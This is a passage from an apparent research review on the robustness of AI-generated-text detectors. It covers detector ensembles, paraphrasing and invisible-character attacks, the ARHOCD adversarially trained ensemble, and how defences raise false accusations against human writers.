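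The members differed in a potentially useful way. On unattacked text, adding BERT to the pair raised the share of GPT-4 text caught from 86.1% to 93.4% but lowered the share of GPT-3 text caught from 89.5% to 75.5%. Under attack, the three-member ensemble still caught more GPT-4 text than RoBERTa alone (84.3% compared with 80.8%). An ensemble that used the same weights for every text could not keep BERT's improvement on GPT-4 without also catching less GPT-3 text.

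### Five encoders under heavier rewriting

Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) found in *Detecting the Machine* that a new domain and an attack can affect an ensemble's members quite differently. They trained five encoders on the HC3 collection of human and ChatGPT answers, then tested them on HC3 and on ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit with machine-written counterparts. A small Qwen model lightly rewrote 200 machine answers from each collection, then rewrote the light versions more heavily. The table shows AUROC against the same human texts each time.

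| Encoder | HC3, original | HC3, light | HC3, heavy | ELI5, original | ELI5, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.964 | 0.975 | 0.879 | 0.953 | 0.899 |
| RoBERTa | 0.990 | 0.991 | 0.962 | 0.944 | 0.876 |
| ELECTRA | 0.942 | 0.965 | 0.857 | 0.954 | 0.897 |
| DistilBERT | 0.990 | 0.951 | 0.857 | 0.946 | 0.871 |
| DeBERTa | 0.885 | 0.923 | 0.900 | 0.525 | 0.589 |

On ELI5, DeBERTa did little better than guessing even before any rewriting, but the other four encoders did well, so an ensemble could have outvoted it. Heavy rewriting, however, lowered the scores of all four: BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA and DistilBERT. Their ELI5 scores were within about one point of each other before rewriting and within three points after heavy rewriting. Only DeBERTa scored higher after heavy rewriting than before, and on ELI5 it was still too weak to help.

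Light rewriting made most of the encoders more accurate, perhaps because the Qwen model added traces of its own. Baidya and colleagues say the rewriting never made text harder to detect, but DistilBERT's score on HC3 fell by four points.

The encoders may have missed different texts even though AUROC fell for all of them. At the default threshold, RoBERTa and DeBERTa each missed 9% of the heavily rewritten HC3 answers, ELECTRA 11%, BERT 13% and DistilBERT 32.5%. The published figures are consistent with all five missing the same 9%, or with no text being missed by all five.

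All five detectors are also encoders. The benchmark covers other families, including style-based classifiers and predictability-based detectors, and its abstract says that all of them were tested against the rewriting. But the published rewriting results include only the encoders, so they can't show whether the other families would still identify the texts that the encoders missed, which is the comparison that matters most for a mixed ensemble.

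### Members that learned the same cues

Detectors of different designs can still make the same mistakes if they learned from the same texts. Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, trained four kinds of classifier on measurements of style and structure, once with the PAN data and once with COLING. By their estimates, the variety of parts of speech contributed most to the verdicts with the PAN data, while the number of paragraphs and how far a file-compression program could shrink the text contributed most with COLING.

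Paragraph count is an example of a cue specific to a dataset. In the COLING test, the machine texts that the best classifier caught had a median of one paragraph, and the human texts that it correctly passed had a median of 17. The machine texts that it missed averaged 13 paragraphs, compared with five for those it caught. Any classifier trained on this data could learn the same shortcut, and adding more classifiers that rely on it would not correct the resulting errors.

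Pudasaini and colleagues nevertheless report large gains from combining their four classifiers. On Ghostbuster, a third collection, the average F1 rose from 64.0 to 94.6 for the PAN-trained classifiers and from 78.6 to 87.1 for the COLING-trained ones. They compare the ensemble with the classifier that had done best on its own benchmark, which may not have been the best of the four on Ghostbuster. They don't report the other three classifiers' scores on Ghostbuster, so one of them could have done nearly as well as the ensemble. The test also involved new domains but no deliberate attack.

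Varying the training data looks like a better way to get different errors. Pudasaini and colleagues tested the best PAN-trained and COLING-trained classifiers on three newer generators:

| Generator | Missed by the PAN-trained classifier | Missed by the COLING-trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 23.3% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.4% | 18.4% |

Under the "any member flags" rule, the two together would miss no more than 3.4% of the text from any of these generators, but they could also wrongly flag a very large share of human texts. In its own test, the COLING-trained classifier flagged 2,753 of 3,720 human texts (74%), so its success with GPT-5.2 may partly reflect a tendency to flag almost anything. The Gemini result is more convincing evidence that the two fail on different texts. The PAN-trained classifier caught nearly all of the Gemini text, although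 it had flagged only 6% of human texts in its own test, while the much less selective COLING-trained classifier missed almost a fifth.

### Evasion that carries over

As with images, an attack on one text detector can also fool others. *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (2025) reports that evasion tuned to one detector carried over to others, and *StealthRL* (2026) reports the same for detectors left out of its tuning.

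An invented example shows how much less an ensemble can help when its members fail on the same texts. Suppose an attack gets 80% of texts past the detector it was tuned to, and two other detectors each miss 10% of all texts independently. A majority vote of the three would miss about 15%. If each of the other two instead had an independent 50% chance of missing any text that got past the first, the vote would miss about 60%. That is still better than 80%, but most of the benefit is gone, and the attacker never needed access to the other two detectors.

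Keeping the ensemble's membership secret gives it only limited protection, because an attacker can develop an attack on a public detector and the same attack may also fool the ensemble's hidden detectors.

### ARHOCD: an ensemble trained on attacks

If attacks can disable some members, an ensemble might do better by strengthening its members and adjusting their weights for each text. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, built ARHOCD, a system that does both. They tested it on hate speech, rumours and extremist posts, not on machine-written text, so it offers a design and some indirect evidence for fake-text detection.

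ARHOCD judges a post in three steps:

1. A language model rephrases the post several times, with instructions to keep its meaning.
2. Five detectors (BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and ALBERT) score the original and every rephrased copy. Ten copies would produce 55 scores.
3. A small network called the weight assignor gives each score a weight, and the weighted average decides the verdict.

The weights start from two rules. A copy of a post gets less weight if the detectors disagree about it, and a detector gets less weight if its scores vary widely across copies of the same post. The weight assignor then learns from labelled posts how to improve on these rules. The second rule is weak because it does not reduce the weight of a detector that gives the same wrong answer for every copy.

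Training uses two separate sets of posts, both with attacked copies added. The detectors train on one set while the weight assignor stays fixed, and the weight assignor trains on the other while the detectors stay fixed. The two stages alternate until the system converges. Because the sets are separate, the weight assignor learns to weight the detectors using posts they have not trained on. The stack that Nguyen and colleagues built lacks this safeguard. Chai and colleagues call their method iterative adversarial training. As they describe it, the attacked copies are made before the alternation starts, so the method is closer to data augmentation than to GREATER, where the attacker changes during training.

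They also offer a mathematical argument for adding detectors. For a plain average over M detectors and N rephrased copies, they derive

P(correct) ≥ 1 − Σ σₘ² / [(N + 1)M²δ²]

where σₘ² is the variance of detector m's scores and δ is the distance between the average expected score and the threshold. The bound rises as M or N grows, but it treats the scores as uncorrelated. Take five detectors with no rephrased copies, a variance of 0.04 each and a δ of 0.2. The bound guarantees a correct verdict at least 80% of the time. If the detectors' scores have a correlation of 0.8, the formula for the variance of an average cuts that guarantee to 16%.

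Chai and colleagues removed or replaced parts of ARHOCD to measure what each contributed. These results are for rumours under a kind of attack absent from training. Accuracy covers both the attacked posts and the posts that were misclassified before the attack.

| Version | Accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full ARHOCD | 82.9% | 13.2% |
| Attacked posts used to train the detectors only | 82.5% | 13.9% |
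| Fixed weights | 81.7% | 14.8% |
| No training on attacked posts | 79.3% | 16.8% |
| RoBERTa as the only detector | 69.2% | 26.2% |

Combining five detectors helped most, adding nearly 14 points of accuracy over RoBERTa, the most accurate single detector. Training on attacked posts added 3.6 points, and replacing fixed weights with learned ones added 1.2. The gain from combining detectors is surprisingly large for five transformers trained on the same data, and it contrasts with the loss that Mobin and Islam saw. But every system in this comparison was tested on the same set of attacked posts, prepared in advance. An attacker who kept querying the full ensemble might have removed much of the gain.

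ARHOCD's lead over other methods was also modest once Chai and colleagues gave those methods five detectors and rephrased or altered copies of each post. The best of these methods had an accuracy of 82.1%. Chai and colleagues compare ARHOCD's attack success rate with that method's 15.4%, but another method, which uses a language model to clean up attacked posts, had a lower rate of 14.2%.

A separate experiment with plain averaging shows how much the rephrasing contributed. On the rumour data, the highest success rate among four attacks on BERT was 75.0%. Averaging BERT's scores over rephrased copies cut this to 31.9%, and using all five detectors cut it to 19.7%.

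That step does not transfer directly to fake-text detection, because a threat remains a threat when a language model rephrases it, but a person's essay becomes partly machine-written. If a detector correctly gives a human essay a score of 0.1 and gives each of ten rephrased copies 0.9, the average is 0.83, and the system would accuse the writer because of text it had generated itself. A developer could still use ARHOCD's alternating training and learned weights, but would need another source of varied evidence, such as members trained on different data.

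## Do the defences raise the number of human writers wrongly flagged?

People correct the grammar in their own writing, paste in paragraphs from web pages along with hidden characters, or put drafts through a translation program. Most robustness tests alter only the machine texts and compare them with unaltered human texts, so a detector could pass by treating every altered text as machine-written.

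### How alteration becomes a false cue

Li, Zhang and colleagues assume that attackers edit only machine texts. That is a fair assumption about attackers, but it causes a problem if the training data also contains edits only in machine texts. Suppose the data contains 1,000 untouched human texts, 500 original machine texts and 500 machine texts paraphrased by a program. Because every paraphrased text is machine-written, the detector can get all 500 right by learning to recognise paraphrasing, which may be much easier than recognising who wrote the original.

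This detector would look very robust on a test built in the same way, because it would catch every paraphrased machine text and the test would contain no paraphrased human texts for it to wrongly flag. If one in ten of the people whose work it later checked had used a paraphrasing tool on their own writing, it would wrongly flag all of that tenth. The training data that Teja and colleagues describe for PIFE does not rule out the same problem.

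The remedy is to alter both human and machine texts. Masrour and colleagues put human documents through humanisers too, and Li, Wan and colleagues randomly cropped, re-wrapped and lightly edited both kinds of text when they trained MELD.

*Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Voznyuk and Grabovoy, 2026) shows how completely a detector can depend on differences in how human and machine texts were processed. In three collections of scientific abstracts, the human texts mostly kept the line breaks of their source files, while many machine texts were a single block. A RoBERTa detector trained on any of these collections had a macro F1 of at least 0.995 on new abstracts from the same collection. On four collections without the formatting difference, it scored 0.333, which is what a detector gets by giving every text the same label. Normalising the formatting before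 training raised that score to 0.652.

RADAR does well in the same study. Voznyuk and Grabovoy re-wrapped machine-written abstracts to match the line breaks of human ones, and compared this with a placebo edit that kept the machine formatting. Beyond the placebo's effect, re-wrapping reversed between 42% and 58% of the correct decisions of a detector trained on HC3, but it barely changed RADAR's average score. However, RADAR trained on paraphrased machine texts and untouched human ones, so any false cue it learned is more likely to involve rewording than line breaks.

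### The two-sided evaluation

In October 2026, Shill and Nandi published a test that applies each attack to human texts as well as machine texts. They sampled 1,440 human and 720 machine documents from RAID and made eleven altered versions of each. They then repeated the test with seven attacks on DetectRL, which has different domains and generators.

The nine detectors were Binoculars, three versions of Fast-DetectGPT with different reference models, Lastde (another zero-shot method), average log-likelihood, average log-rank, RADAR and a RoBERTa detector trained on HC3. For each one, Shill and Nandi set the threshold at the 99th percentile of scores for half the unaltered human documents. They checked it on the other half, where the detectors flagged an average of 1.1% of documents in RAID and 0.9% in DetectRL. They then kept the threshold fixed, so any further false accusations came from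 the attacks.

They also computed AUROC in two ways. Let S be the detector's scores, H the human texts and M the machine texts, with a subscript a for versions altered by attack a:

one-sided AUROC = AUROC(S(H), S(Mₐ))

two-sided AUROC = AUROC(S(Hₐ), S(Mₐ))

The table shows what happened on RAID when the attack inserted invisible zero-width characters.

| Detector | AUROC, no attack | One-sided AUROC | Two-sided AUROC | Altered machine texts flagged | Altered human texts flagged |
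|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 95% | 98% |
| Log-rank | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 79% | 81% |
| Binoculars | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 80% | 62% |
| Lastde | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 22% | 10% |
| RADAR | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0% | 0% |

Under the attack, log-likelihood flagged nearly everything that contained the invisible characters, including 98% of the human documents. Its AUROC, the usual one-sided measure, nevertheless rose from mediocre to an almost perfect 0.996. On DetectRL, log-likelihood and log-rank each flagged all 1,440 human documents.

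The shift in scores explains the result. Shill and Nandi report that zero-width characters moved both kinds of text towards "machine", human texts by 2.3 times the original gap between the average human and machine scores, and machine texts by 1.4 times that gap. If the human average starts at 0 and the machine average at 1, they end at 2.3 and 2.4. Altered machine texts therefore score far above unaltered human texts but almost the same as altered human texts.

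One-sided AUROC rose in 39 of the 162 combinations of detector and attack in the two collections, and 31 of those gains were statistically significant. None of the combinations showed a significant gain in the two-sided test, and 93 were significantly worse than with no attack.

A detector can become more accurate on unaltered text and still wrongly flag more human documents under attack. Giving Fast-DetectGPT a stronger pair of reference models raised its AUROC on unaltered RAID texts from 0.828 to 0.854, but also raised the share of human documents it flagged after zero-width insertion from 2% to 99.9%.

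Combining detectors would not automatically help either, even with a rule that avoids the extra false alarms caused by flagging a text whenever any one detector does. Based on the figures in the table, a majority vote of log-likelihood, log-rank and Binoculars would have flagged at least 70% of the altered human texts. With RADAR and the HC3 detector in place of log-rank and Binoculars, the vote would have flagged almost none of them, but it would also have caught almost none of the altered machine texts.

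These figures are a worst case, because the attack inserted far more invisible characters than a pasted paragraph is likely to contain, leaving almost no run of three characters intact. Eight of RAID's eleven attacks, including misspellings and synonym swaps, never raised the share of human texts flagged above 2%. Normalisation cut the log-likelihood detector's false positive rate after zero-width insertion from 98.5% to 1.0%.

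Normalisation has to be fairly selective, though. A table of 47 look-alike letters did not raise the FPR of any detector on unaltered human text. Unicode's full list of 1,861 changed 15% of the unaltered RAID documents and raised the FPR of four of the nine detectors.

### What happened to the adversarially trained detector

Eight of the nine detectors had no adversarial training, so the evaluation is mainly evidence about how to test a defence. The exception, RADAR, had a worrying result for back-translation (translating a text into another language and back). On DetectRL, its one-sided AUROC rose from 0.921 to 0.956, and it caught 43% of the altered machine texts, up from 41% before they were altered. But it also flagged 37% of the altered human texts, and its two-sided AUROC was 0.554, little better than guessing.

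The other eight detectors flagged almost none of the back-translated human texts, but they also caught no more than 9% of the machine ones. RADAR therefore looked robust largely because it flagged back-translated text whether a human or a machine had written it. This would be expected of a detector trained on reworded machine texts but no reworded human ones.

Two facts complicate this explanation. RADAR flagged only 3% of human texts on RAID after paraphrasing, while one version of Fast-DetectGPT, with no adversarial training, flagged 20%. The comparison also includes no version of RADAR without adversarial training, so its training data or network could be responsible instead. A back-translated text can still be wrongly flagged, even though a program chose its words. Someone who drafts in Spanish and submits a machine translation has done the thinking, and an institution that permits this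 should not want a detector that flags it.

### Paraphrasing as a defence

Since paraphrasing seemed to make text look more machine-like, Shill and Nandi also tested whether a detector could use it. The detector would paraphrase every incoming document and score the results, because an attacker can tailor a document to the detector but can't control how a paraphraser will change it. They took 100 human and 100 machine documents from RAID, plus attacked versions of the machine documents, and made five paraphrases of each.

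This defence made detection worse. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC dropped from 0.95 to 0.81 on unattacked documents and from 0.96 to 0.77 when the machine texts had been attacked. The average score fell from 4.56 to −0.50 for machine texts and from −0.24 to −1.68 for human texts, so the gap between them shrank from 4.80 to 1.18. Shill and Nandi explain that the paraphraser replaces traces of the original author with its own. An operator who used this defence would have to miss more machine texts or wrongly flag more human writers.

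### Editing by people and by language models

Insertions of invisible characters are artificial, but there is good evidence about ordinary editing too. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, obtained 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native speakers of English, each with a version that a professional editor had corrected. They ran 13 detectors on both. These are the shares flagged among manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, which they treat as free of AI:

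| Detector | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE (supervised) | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The same corrections made some detectors more likely to flag human writing and others less likely, but editing mattered much less than the choice of detector and threshold. RADAR, used as its developers released it, wrongly flagged nearly nine in ten of these writers, whether or not anyone had edited their work.

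*Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) reports a larger effect from light editing by a language model. GLTR, a detector based on how predictable each word is, flagged 6.8% of untouched human texts and 40.9% after GPT-4o had made extremely minor changes. After similar changes by Llama-2-7B, the commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero flagged 43% and 65%.

More recent figures for peer reviews are much lower. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, had language models polish human reviews written before ChatGPT. Pangram labelled none of the originals as AI-generated but 3.1% of the polished versions, and GPTZero's rate rose from 1% to 3.4%. Grammarly-style grammar edits did not cause the same problem. Putting the polished reviews through a humaniser made the detectors more likely to label them as AI. Signs of humanising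 may have triggered those labels, though the humaniser had also replaced more of the reviewers' own words.

### Why a threshold doesn't travel

A threshold that wrongly flags 1% of one group of human writers can wrongly flag a much larger share of another. Suppose each group's scores follow a bell curve and the threshold is at the first group's 99th percentile, 2.33 standard deviations above its average. If the second group's average is half a standard deviation higher than the first's, the same threshold flags 3.4% of the second group. If it is a whole standard deviation higher, the threshold flags 9.2%.

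Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, measured such differences in 1,882 Russian documents, including 803 human-written ones published before 2022. He argues that strict briefs, editorial rules and templates can move a text's style closer to what detectors classify as machine-written. He tested a classifier that used 22 style features on 18 groups of documents held out of training, such as a whole genre or source. At a fixed threshold, the median FPR was 3.8%, but it ranged from 2.6% to 31%. The median was 6.6% for scientific prose and 1.3% for news. Kirichenko notes that all of the formal texts were scientific papers, so genre rather than formality could explain the difference.

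A second classifier, which received only the name of each text's source, had a median AUROC of 1.0 and a median FPR of 100%. Both are possible because the machine texts still scored above the human ones, but every human text from an unfamiliar source also scored above the threshold and was wrongly flagged.

Kirichenko cites *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, an audit by the economists Jabarian and Imas (2025). They tested three commercial detectors and an open RoBERTa detector on 1,992 human passages in six genres and machine-written counterparts. Even with a threshold chosen separately for each genre, RoBERTa wrongly flagged between 31% (Amazon reviews) and 78% (news) of the human passages.

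Pangram's best threshold also varied, from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1.0 for novels. This made little difference because its scores for human and machine text were far apart. It flagged no human passages at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.1% of them at a threshold of 0.1. Shifts between populations cause the most errors when human and machine scores overlap.

Jabarian and Imas recommend that an institution first choose a "policy cap", the highest FPR it will accept, and then adjust each detector's threshold to meet it. Pangram was the only detector that met a cap of 0.5% without losing much of its ability to catch machine text. The human passages were unedited and came from public datasets, which commercial developers may have used for training, so the detectors could be somewhat less accurate in practice than these results suggest.

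Length can shift scores as much as genre can. When Shill and Nandi cut documents to 50 words, RADAR's catch rate rose from 24% to 74%, but it also flagged 61% of the human texts. Fast-DetectGPT still flagged 1% of human texts, but its catch rate fell from 72% to 32%, while Binoculars remained stable. MELD's stored threshold, meant to flag 1% of human texts, flagged 1.6% of those in its validation set and 5.5% of those with up to 192 words. Li, Wan and colleagues therefore recommend recalibrating the threshold on human texts from each new population.

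### What two more percentage points mean

Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, of which 10% are machine-written, with a detector that catches 90% of machine texts. It correctly flags 900 of the 1,000 machine-written essays. The number of false accusations depends on the FPR among the other 9,000:

| FPR | Correct flags | False flags | Share of accusations that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 90 | 9% |
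| 3% | 900 | 270 | 23% |

The extra two points produce 180 more false accusations. Only 100 machine-written essays are still escaping, so even a defence that caught all of them would add fewer correct flags than false ones. But if most cheats disguise their essays and the undefended detector catches only 20%, a defence that restored the catch rate to 90% would add 700 correct flags, and the university would have to decide whether they were worth 180 more false ones.

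A small group of writers can account for most of the increase. If 5% of the human essays had been through a translation program, and the detector flagged 37% of those and 1% of the rest, the overall false positive rate would be 2.8%. About two thirds of the wrongly flagged essays would be translated ones.

### Comparing detectors fairly

The catch rates of a defended and an undefended detector are comparable only if both have the same false positive rate (FPR). Most of DAMAGE's apparent advantage over its baseline, for example, disappeared once both had the same FPR.

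The human texts used to set that FPR must also include texts that people have edited in the same ways as the attacked machine texts. Suppose that, with thresholds set on unedited human texts at an FPR of 1%, an undefended detector catches 20% of attacked machine texts and a defended one catches 60%. Suppose also that editing doesn't change human scores on the undefended detector but raises them by one standard deviation on the defended one. The defended detector then flags 9.2% of edited human texts. If all the scores follow bell curves of equal width, raising its threshold until it flags only 1% of edited human texts cuts its catch rate to 23%, which is close to the undefended detector's 20% and means that nearly all of its advantage came from flagging edited text.

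Researchers should also report the FPR separately for each kind of edit, text length and group of writers, because a low average can hide a very high rate for a few people. Measuring an FPR of 1% to within about 0.4 percentage points requires roughly 2,400 human texts for each group.
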